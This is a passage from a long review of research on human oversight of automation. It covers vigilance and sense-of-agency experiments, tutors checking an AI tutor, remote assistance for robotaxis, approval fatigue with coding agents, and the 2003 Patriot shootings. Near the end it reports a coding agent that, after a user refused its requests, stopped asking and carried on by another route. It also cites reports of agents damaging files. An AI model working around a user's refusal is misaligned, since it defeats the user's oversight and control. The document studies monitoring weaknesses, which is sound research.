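| Redirecting missiles | 42 | 8, 12 or 16 | – | Overload |
| Checking drones' health | 5 | 5 to 20 | – | Overload |
| Spotting a vanished drone | 34 | 4 to 24 | 7 seconds per clip | Overload |
| Judging hazards around a car or drone | 18 | 1 | Short trials | Difficulty of one vehicle |
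| Checking images from drones | 131 | 4 | 2 hours | Boredom and fatigue |
| Searching for four targets | 30 | 4 | 4 hours | Boredom |
| Catching malfunctions the automation missed | 40 | 1 | 30 minutes, four times | Competing tasks |
| Catching a single failure | – | 1 | 30 minutes | Overload and boredom |

None of these experiments combined a long watch, rare failures and different numbers of vehicles, as a test of the hospital operator's job would need to. One reason may be the number of participants required. If each person meets only one failure, the researchers learn only whether that person caught it. In the earlier calculation, an operator caught 60 percent of silent failures with five robots and 30 percent with ten. Researchers would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, by a standard statistical formula. They would need nearly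 400 in each group to detect a drop from 60 percent to 50 between the start and end of a watch, which is about the size of the average vigilance decrement. Testing whether the drop is steeper with ten robots than with five would take even more people.

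## Experiments on control, feedback and effort

A direct test of the futility claim would change whether an operator's interventions affect the outcome, keep the rest of the job the same, and measure how closely the operator watches. Most experiments do only part of this. Some change how much influence people have, and others change only how much they believe they have. Many measure a feeling of control or how fast people press a key, but not whether they stop paying attention.

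### The feeling of control

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, varied how much control participants actually had over a simulated aircraft. In each trial another aircraft, marked by a red circle, appeared on the flight path. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to execute it. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set the heading, so participants only pressed the button. At the fourth the computer did everything while participants watched. The 13 participants worked at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and had no particular expertise in flying.

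People who rate their own control may give the answer that seems expected, so the researchers also used an indirect measure. People tend to judge the gap between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement, an effect called intentional binding. In the experiment, a message saying whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay. A longer estimate indicates a weaker sense of agency. At the highest level of automation, there was no button press, so a green light and a sound marked the start of the delay.

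The more the computer did, the longer people's time estimates became, except at the shortest delay, where automation made no significant difference. Participants also gave lower ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, which was accurate. The time estimates are more surprising, because at the first three levels the participant pressed the same button to start the manoeuvre. Choosing and setting the heading beforehand evidently contributed to the feeling of having caused it. An operator who only approves a computer's choices may therefore feel little connection with what follows.

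However, the red circle marked every conflict, so participants with hardly any sense of agency would have noticed the conflicts as easily as anyone else. Berberian and colleagues left for later research the question of whether a stronger sense of agency goes with better performance.

People can also feel control that they don't have. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, asked 24 people to press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86 percent of trials, the computer stopped the circle regardless of what they did, and participants knew that this happened often. They still rated their control over those stops at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 6.8 when the key worked. When the circle flashed as they pressed the key, that rating rose to 6.1, although the flash had nothing to do with stopping the circle. Flashes at random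 moments lowered the rating. A similar flash could probably make a stop button that doesn't work feel a little more effective, so operators' feelings are a poor guide to whether the button works.

Another way to strengthen the feeling of control is to tell people what the machine is about to do. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, by Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, reports two experiments that tested this with an aircraft supervision task. Messages about what the system would do next made people more willing to accept its actions and improved performance. Knowing what comes next gives an operator no extra power to change it, so the improvement may come from feeling more in control, as the researchers' theory proposes. The messages could also have helped by guiding attention, since an operator who knows that a robot is about to turn left knows where to look and can tell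 at once if it turns right.

### Believing that control is possible

*Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom* (Struk, Scholer and Danckert, 2021) provides the clearest separation of believed control from actual control. In the experiment, 82 students played 80 hands of rock-paper-scissors against a computer that chose at random. The researchers falsely told about half the students that the computer followed a strategy they could discover and exploit, and told the others the truth. Both groups won about a third of their hands and had no influence over the result.

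Students who believed they could beat the computer rated their boredom at 28 out of 100, compared with 43 in the other group. They spent longer choosing each move (2.6 seconds versus 1.5) and varied their play more. They also cared more about winning and found the game more frustrating.

The futility argument predicts this result, and real influence can't explain it because none of the students had any. But the false instructions also gave students a puzzle to solve. Those who knew the computer played at random had nothing to work out, so they had no reason to spend longer on each move. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of hoping to gain control from the effect of having something to think about.

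An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that repeated failure doesn't necessarily make people give up. Struk and colleagues told all 194 students that the computer had an exploitable strategy, then rigged the game so that half of them lost all 20 hands and the other half won all 20. The losers felt much less control (19 out of 100, compared with 78 for the winners), but they were less bored and tried a wider range of strategies. Across both groups, boredom was highest among students who felt either very little control or a great deal. An operator whose button fails 20 times might likewise keep trying to make it work, and give up only after concluding that nothing will.

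An illusion of control can also make people persist longer. In Studer, Geniole and colleagues' *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020), 70 adults tried to light a bulb by pressing one of two buttons. The buttons did nothing, and the bulb lit in 30, 50 or 70 percent of trials depending on the group. People who saw it light more often believed they had more control. In the next stage, the bulb lit half the time for everyone. Participants were paid each time it lit, with the payment reduced from ten cents to one, and could stop whenever they liked. The three groups completed an average of 148, 159 and 169 trials out of a possible 200, and each extra ten points of rated control was associated with about 12 more trials.

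In their second experiment, Studer and colleagues had 99 men compete against an invented opponent who gradually became harder to beat. Men who had earlier seen the bulb light 75 percent of the time stayed about 18 rounds longer than those who had seen it light 25 percent. Differences in rated control did not explain the effect this time, so success may have encouraged the men in some other way. Staying was also a bad idea, since each round cost money and the odds were against them. Both experiments counted how many times people kept playing, which they could do while thinking about something else.

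People also seem to like having influence when it brings them no extra money. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, measured influence by how much the likely outcomes differ between two actions:

divergence = H(M) − ½ [H(P₁) + H(P₂)]

Here P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the outcomes under each action, M is their average, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty in Douer and Meyer's formula. In the earlier example, 70 percent of robots heading for the glass corrected themselves. A stop button that doesn't work has a divergence of zero, because a crash is equally likely whether or not the operator presses it. A button that always works has a divergence of 0.17 bits. If 99 percent of robots corrected themselves, the same perfect button would have a divergence of only 0.005 bits. The divergence is therefore low both when a button fails and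 when operators hardly ever need it.

Mistry and Liljeholm asked 24 students to choose between virtual casino rooms, each with two slot machines. In some rooms both machines gave out coloured tokens with the same odds. In others the odds differed, so the choice of machine influenced which token a student was likely to get. When the expected winnings were equal, students chose the rooms with differing odds significantly more often. The winnings were imaginary, and choosing a room takes much less effort than watching a screen all night. The result helps explain why someone might dislike a job without influence, but they could still do it carefully.

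### Effort over a few seconds

In the colour-naming experiments by Frömer and colleagues, people responded slightly faster when winning depended on their performance than when it depended on a coin flip. Brain recordings from 44 of them give a more direct view of their attention. In the last half second before each word appeared, an electrical signal that psychologists associate with preparing to respond was stronger when performance counted. Offering a dollar instead of ten cents also strengthened the signal more when performance counted than when it didn't, although this difference was only just statistically significant. People tended to respond faster and more accurately after a stronger signal.

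People therefore seem to prepare less when they know that effort won't help, even before there is anything to respond to. However, participants' pupils were larger when performance didn't count, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Other experiments use a task developed by Eitam and colleagues to test whether people respond faster when their actions have immediate effects. In *Immediate action effects motivate actions based on the stimulus–response relationship*, people reacted faster when a keypress had an immediate effect than when the effect was delayed or absent. The benefit depended on the stimulus, as people made the same keypress faster after a stimulus they had learned to associate with an immediate effect.

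*How agency shapes behavior and performance* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles monitoring more closely. People with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had to respond only to rare sequences of colours. Both groups made fewer false alarms when their response had an immediate effect than when the effect came 400 milliseconds later. Without the hit rates, it is unclear whether they told the sequences apart better or were more cautious about responding.

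These results support the futility argument less than they seem to. According to *A differential impact of action–effect temporal contiguity on different measures*, earlier work suggests that money, general motivation and conscious considerations play little part in the faster responses. An operator who decides that watching is pointless is making a conscious judgement, so a different process is probably involved. The research may still matter for the design of stop buttons, because delays of less than half a second slow people's responses in these experiments, and the stop signal in the hospital example took two seconds to arrive.

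Control may also affect what people notice. In *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing*, people searched through moving items while controlling the motion of one of them. The researchers predicted that people would search more efficiently when they happened to control the target, and concluded that self-motion does have a special status in visual processing. If the same is true of robots, an operator steering one of twenty by hand might notice its problems sooner than those of the others.

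### Mind wandering under automation

Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian's *Influence of automation on mind wandering frequency in sustained attention* (2018) varied how much influence people had over a simulated drone and also asked about their attention. Seventeen people supervised the drone for 45 minutes on each of two days, and an obstacle appeared in its path about every 45 seconds. On one day, participants decided whether the drone should turn left or right. On the other, the drone decided and they clicked to acknowledge each turn, so they clicked about as often in both sessions. If the drone turned the wrong way, they could order an emergency descent. About every two minutes, a second screen displayed a question about what they had just been thinking.

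Participants' minds wandered more in the second half of the session when the drone chose the turns, but about as often at the end as at the start when participants chose them. Clicking less can't explain this difference. But participants also found the automated session less demanding, and the drone made only one mistake in it. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that people had either come to trust the drone or lost their sense of agency and disengaged, but could not tell which.

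In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested the role of trust by varying how often the automatic pilot made mistakes. Each of 16 people supervised one that chose the wrong side 5 times in 67 and another that did so 27 times in 67. They rated their trust in the first at 3.8 out of 5 and in the second at 2.9, but their minds wandered about equally often with both. Across the two sessions, thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten.

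This counts against trust as the main cause of mind wandering. It also counts against the version of the futility argument in which people pay attention according to how often it makes a difference. Each person supervising the worse pilot had 27 chances to prevent a collision, compared with five for the better pilot, so if that version were right, people's minds should have wandered less with the worse pilot.

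This result is tentative for two reasons. An orange circle marked each impending collision, so participants didn't have to watch closely, and they caught about nine in ten errors with either pilot. The study also had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that a loss of agency might explain the mind wandering, since the drone flew itself in both sessions, but they didn't measure the sense of agency.

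Mind wandering doesn't always increase during a session. In a later study, *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, people monitored automated drones alongside other work, and the amount of mind wandering stayed about the same throughout. The researchers thought participants might have sensed that the end was near and started paying attention again. Experience may also matter. Gouraud and colleagues contrast their novices with pilots in an earlier study, who had thousands of hours of experience with autopilots and whose minds wandered from the start.

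### Checking after a robot or a colleague

A person who checks a reliable machine's work rarely finds anything to correct. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied this situation with 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. About half worked alone. The others received pictures with defects already marked, and believed a robot had marked them. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked. Each picture was blurred except in a small window that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it they inspected and how long they took.

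Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered around 90 percent of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and rated their effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues concluded that students with the robot kept up the routine of searching but looked less attentively.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests. The test statistic (Z = −1.83) would give a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test, so the researchers seem to have used a one-sided test.

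Social loafing is the tendency to try less hard in groups. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people shared checking with a human colleague. In two aviation studies, pairs caught no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In simulations of a chemical plant, people checked automated decisions less when they worked in pairs. In one of these simulations, the two people together checked about as many decisions as one person alone, so the second person brought no significant benefit.

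In a document-checking experiment, the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable. In another chemical-plant simulation, second checkers put in substantially less effort when they could see a reliable colleague's results, but not when those results were hidden. They didn't put the effort they saved into the parallel task that was theirs alone, which makes it less likely that they were moving their attention to more useful work.

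Cymek then tested whether this would happen when people had only one task. Participants searched simulated breast scans for the letter E among similar shapes. In one experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed came from a colleague. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the images, then stopped, which left nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors found an average of 3.1 of these targets and spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 3.2 targets and 7.6 seconds for people working alone. Neither difference was significant.

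First inspectors spent the longest, 8.9 seconds, perhaps because they knew someone would see their marks. In a companion experiment that hid each inspector's results from the other, neither made less effort than people working alone. Cymek suggests people may be more inclined to rely on a colleague when they are busy with other tasks. An operator giving routine instructions to a fleet of robots would be in that position.

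### Trust, boredom and rare signals

People whose checking has little effect usually also have a reliable partner, a dull job and few faults to find. Any of these might make them less attentive. The table shows which explanations would have predicted the main findings.

| Finding | Little influence | Trust | Rare signals | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds wandered increasingly when a drone flew itself, but not when people chose the turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
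| Minds wandered about as much with 27 autopilot errors as with 5 | No | No | No | Possibly |
| People missed more defects after a faultless robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Second checkers of documents did less after a reliable colleague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Second inspectors of breast scans did about as well as people working alone | No | No | No | Possibly |
| People thought longer about a game they believed they could beat | Yes | – | – | Possibly |

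Boredom fits so many of the findings partly because few of these researchers measured it. The first three explanations are hard to separate because when a partner is more reliable, people trust it more, there are fewer errors to find, and the checker has less chance to make a difference.

In the circuit-board experiment, students working alone had searched pictures containing 72 unmarked defects before the robot's first mistake, and they found about 80 percent of defects overall. The pictures given to students working after the robot had contained no unmarked defects by then. People who rarely find anything tend to miss more, so the second group might have done worse even if they had never heard of the robot and believed their work was essential.

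The contrast with the breast-scan experiment fits this explanation fairly well. People working alone in that experiment had only nine targets in every 80 images, compared with 24 defects in every 80 circuit boards. Their experience was therefore closer to that of second inspectors, who had none left to find, and the two groups did about equally well. But the experiments also differed in whether the partner was a robot or a person and how hard the targets were to see, so this comparison can't settle whether the explanation is right.

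The strongest evidence that influence itself matters comes from the rock-paper-scissors and colour-naming experiments. Participants had no reliable partner to trust, and the researchers kept the chances of winning about equal. But neither task required participants to watch for an event that might never happen. In the experiments that involved monitoring or inspection, influence changed along with trust, the number of errors or the difficulty of the job. A better test would give two groups of inspectors the same machine, which misses the same number of defects for each group, but tell one group that the factory ignores its corrections.

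### Varying load and power to intervene together

None of the studies reviewed here varied both how many systems a person watched and whether intervening worked. The simulator experiments with different numbers of vehicles gave everyone working controls, and the experiments on influence gave everyone the same number of things to watch. The studies therefore can't show whether a larger fleet makes people more likely to stop pressing a button that has no effect.

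A suitable experiment would need at least four groups, each supervising either five or twenty robots with a stop button that either works or acts too late. If the effects of more robots and a late button simply add up, the late button should reduce attention by the same amount with five robots as with twenty. If watching twenty robots already feels hopeless, the late button might make little further difference there. Or it might make a larger difference with twenty robots, because watching them takes more effort and people have more reason to stop once they see no benefit.

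Measuring attention would be difficult. People who see a robot fail have no reason to press a button they know is useless, so counting presses would make them look inattentive even if they had noticed every failure. Researchers could pay them to report failures in some other way, but that would give them a new reason to watch. Eye tracking would avoid this problem, but it might not show what people noticed, since the students who inspected circuit boards missed defects in pictures they had almost completely uncovered. Researchers could test what people had noticed by asking them, without warning, at the end of the shift which robots had failed, but this would work only once with each person.

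## Studies of people who oversee deployed robots and AI systems

Participants in the experiments so far knew they would finish within hours, or at most a couple of weeks, whereas people with real oversight jobs do them for months, usually alongside other work. Most of the evidence about them comes from interviews, company records and official inquiries. Few of these sources include planted failures, so it is often easier to learn how overseers feel about the job than how well they do it.

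### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

Faas and colleagues studied eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course in which 159 students discussed weekly exercises with an AI chat assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five of these conversations every week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors read the conversations afterwards, so they could not stop a bad answer from reaching a student and could only hope to improve later answers.

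The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant during the course. At the required rate, eight tutors would read 480 of them in twelve weeks, or about a fifth, provided that no two tutors read the same one.

One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and attended two workshops, after six and twelve weeks. Nobody on the research team helped run the course, which should have made it easier for the tutors to complain.

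Six tutors in the first workshop and all eight in the second found the work repetitive. They called it "tiring", "boring" and "like a chore", and one eventually did not want to read the conversations any more. They generally found the amount of work manageable, so it was not the main problem. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons" because they saw a tutor's job as helping students, not overseeing an AI.

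The tutors' other main complaint was that they could not see whether their comments had any effect. Seven tutors raised this in the first workshop and all eight in the second. For the first two months, nobody used the comments to adjust the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them change what students saw. The tutors did not dislike the correcting itself, and one described commenting on the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit".

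The tutors were also unsure what the assistant was supposed to do. One noticed having judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in different conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that better software cannot solve this, because someone in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer. Until that is decided, tutors cannot tell whether a comment is right, even if it changes the assistant.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes:

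| Change | What it did | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations, for example by length | Liked it, because they could choose more interesting ones |
| Saving for later | Kept a conversation for another time | Said little about it, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Wanted comments more often |
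| Peer sharing | Posted a conversation where all the tutors could discuss it | Felt more of a sense of community |
| Student messaging | Sent a message to the student concerned | Some found it a more direct way to intervene |
| New instructions for the assistant | Turned the tutors' most common comments into shorter explanations and less revealing hints | Wanted their comments to keep changing the assistant |

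After the changes, seven tutors gave higher ratings for what the researchers call mastery, and the eighth gave the same rating. But the three questions behind that rating covered whether tutors received information about their performance and had clear goals, not whether their comments changed the assistant. The only question about affecting other people's lives was part of a separate rating, for relatedness, which all but one tutor scored the same or lower than before.

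In the final workshop, the tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot give overseers a sense of impact when their interventions do not reliably reach the system and the people it affects. The tutors expected that more influence on the assistant would make the repetition easier to bear. The futility claim predicts the same, but nobody tested the tutors' guess.

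Eight tutors are enough to show that capable overseers can come to doubt the point of their work, and to reveal reasons that a questionnaire might have missed, but not to show how common such doubts are. The tutors worked on one course and discussed their experiences in groups of four, so they were neither a random sample nor independent of one another. Even if all eight shared a doubt, its prevalence could not be estimated with a standard 95 percent confidence interval, which for a random sample of eight would put it at 63 percent or more.

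More seriously, the researchers did not measure attention. They did not plant bad answers or check how many of the assistant's real mistakes the tutors caught. A bored tutor may have read as carefully in the last week as in the first. The tutors brought up the oversight task less and less in their weekly meetings, which is the closest evidence of withdrawal but could also mean that they had got used to the task. The study also had no comparison group, and the six changes came together about three weeks before the end, when the tutors' own coursework was probably getting heavier.

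Making the work more enjoyable could also direct attention to the wrong places. In earlier workshops, Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred other approaches, including concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The conversation filter similarly let people concentrate on conversations they enjoyed, but the assistant's worst answers may well have been in the dull ones.

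### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Waymo (2026) reported in *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. That is about 43 cars per person, although many will have been parked or charging. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If moving cars averaged 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 were moving at a typical moment, or about 17 per person.

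The staff's job is to answer requests. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of global operations, told a US senator that they "provide advice only when requested" by the car's software, according to The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* adds that the staff do not passively monitor live feeds. Either ratio would be alarming if they had to spot dangerous driving on a wall of screens, because checking 17 cars for five seconds each would take nearly a minute and a half.

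This makes the job very different from the hospital operator's. Nobody has to watch 43 cars continuously, so the decline in detection on crowded displays does not apply. The number of cars matters because several may need help at once. If each request takes a minute and staff are busy at most 70 percent of the time, the limit suggested by the studies of busy operators, the 70 people on duty could answer about 2,900 requests an hour, or one for every eight miles driven.

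No public data show whether the real intervention rate is near that. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes the answers of seven driverless-vehicle developers: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot estimate how many vehicles one person can serve.

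Markey had also asked how long a vehicle waits before a person starts dealing with its request. The report instead gives network delay, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds at the companies that disclosed it. At Waymo it was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those overseas. Network delay could matter a great deal when someone steers a car remotely, which Tesla lets its staff do at up to 10 miles an hour. When staff give advice instead, the vehicle's wait for a free person is likely to matter more, and unlike network delay, that wait grows when a company gives each person more cars.

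In the report's main safety incident, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant was already attending to the car, so this was an error of judgement or information, not a failure to notice a request. The report does not give the assistant's workload or time on shift, so the incident cannot support the claim about numbers. It does suggest that remote advice can affect what a car does, because the car acted on dangerous advice that the companies had assured Markey their software would ignore.

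Operators who only respond to requests for help will miss silent failures, such as a car misreading a road without registering any uncertainty. The companies say the vehicle must be safe without its remote operators. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if nobody responds to one of the company's driverless trucks, it should perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This fallback removes the need for constant human vigilance only if the software detects when it needs help.

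Waiting for requests may still be dull. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days in a row. They must complete training on fatigue and leave their desks during breaks, and they can take time off when too tired to work. The company limits phone use and irrelevant conversation at work. These rules would have removed most of the distractions in the four-hour MIT missions, but they would not have given the participants more to do. Whether Aurora's staff are bored depends on how often the trucks request help, which the company did not disclose.

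May Mobility told the senator that its remote assistants suggest driving choices, or approve ones that the vehicle proposes, when these may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. The vehicle's software can still reject, adjust or delay what they suggest. Programmers who work with AI agents make similar decisions, often many times an hour.

### Approving what coding agents do

Coding agents are AI systems that write, edit and run software on a user's computer. Many prompt the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people who see too many of these prompts develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

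Users accepted 93 percent of the prompts at the time of that article, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither number shows whether people read the prompts, because if 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people have more reasons to reject plans than commands, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wants.

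Anthropic also planted failures in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This 12-point drop is close to the average vigilance decrement in Teichner's review. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so most of the problem was there from the start. The later refusal rate was only slightly higher than the 3 percent rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts of any kind.

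The testers may have been less careful than people at work, because they used an environment created for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late in a session come from different people. Those who had reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the beginning. Anthropic was also testing an automated check that it wanted to make the default, so it had an interest in the comparison.

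Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose which to use and may have used them for different kinds of work, which could contribute to the difference.

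In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In an earlier test, the check had let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user had authorised. Anthropic acknowledged that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

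### Fatigue or justified trust

A programmer who approves commands without reading them may have good reason to. If reading a prompt takes five seconds and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, catching each dangerous command takes about 14 hours of reading. Skipping the prompts is justified trust if a dangerous command would only delete a scratch file, but complacency if it would delete a company's customer database, which is well worth 14 hours to protect. A fatigued programmer may know that a prompt is worth reading and still approve it unread.

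Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found signs of both trust and fatigue. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission prompts. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

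Many people who oversee agents seem to pay closer attention when the risk is higher. In the survey, 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. Interviewees also worried less when the agent worked in a closed environment where it could do little damage.

Other interviewees came closer to giving up. One was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another admitted to reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that infers a user's preferences from past approvals, because those approvals may reflect exhaustion.

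The survey answers are self-reported, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt them. Nearly half of the respondents thought they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous request. The two groups had different jobs and different things at stake, so the figures don't prove that the respondents were wrong about themselves. But people who have stopped noticing prompts are unlikely to know how many they have missed.

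Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study suggests that neglect is not the only reason. The Decoder reported that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. According to Blockchain News, this rises to over 40 percent among users with 750 sessions, who also interrupt the agent more often than new users do, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5.

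Experienced users thus seem to move from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed ("on the loop"). That could be a sensible use of their attention, but more interruptions do not prove better monitoring. Without approval prompts, interrupting is one of the few ways left to stop the agent, and the figures don't measure how many mistakes users missed. Anthropic also cautions, in text that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to suit a preference for independence.

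For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Few watched agents closely as the agents worked, and most relied on reviewing the result. One developer read and approved every line of important software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use for long. The researchers suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks, which were quick to finish and easy to check afterwards.

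That explanation fits justified trust, but it may already be out of date. Anthropic now describes leaving its newer models running for hours on large tasks, so an early mistake can spoil much more work before anyone reviews it. One developer also had a reason that resembles futility. Correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, which would make watching less worthwhile.

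Refusing a request can seem just as ineffective. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method stayed within the limits that the refusals were meant to set. Agents often look for alternatives when a user says no, and many of these are harmless, but a user who repeatedly sees this happen may decide that refusing is pointless.

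Even a user who reads an approval prompt carefully may miss the danger, because the prompt may not mention it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. Shortcomings in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information, so at least six involved both. A prompt may show only, for example, that the agent wants to run a particular script, and not that the script will delete a folder.

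The 80 cases make up 28 percent of the reports, and 25 percent of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. The similarity between these figures does not show that turning off the checks makes little difference to the risk, because they come from different sets of tools and users. Reports of damage also leave out the sessions in which a prompt prevented it.

### Several agents at once

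Running more agents increases the number of prompts and makes it harder to follow what is happening. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study said it was impossible to perceive what an agent's subagents, the helpers it assigns parts of a task, were doing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users have to do their own work while overseeing the agents, and argues that prolonged use also erodes the skills that oversight requires.

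These sources make it plausible that people review requests less well when they supervise more AI agents, but none of them compares how well people review requests from one agent and from several. Anthropic's experiment varied how many prompts people had already seen, not how many agents they supervised.

The fan-out formula suggests how running more agents could lead people to stop reading the prompts. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained of having to click something every 10 seconds. If an agent works for 10 seconds between prompts and the user takes 5 seconds to read each one, the user can handle 10 / 5 + 1 = 3 agents, with no time for anything else. A user who clicks "approve" after 1 second can keep 11 agents running.

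## Military evidence on one operator supervising many weapons

An operator who approves an automated weapon's actions without checking them may kill the wrong people, so some researchers and campaigners want limits on how much one person may supervise. The military evidence includes two well-documented accidents and a series of exercises with large swarms of robots. But the accidents did not result from one person supervising too many weapons, and the robots in the exercises were unarmed.

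### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement (human in the loop). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where it has to tell missiles from friendly aircraft.

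During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence.

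The inquiry found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery didn't have the codes to send a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the surrounding airspace. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many models available worldwide, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them.

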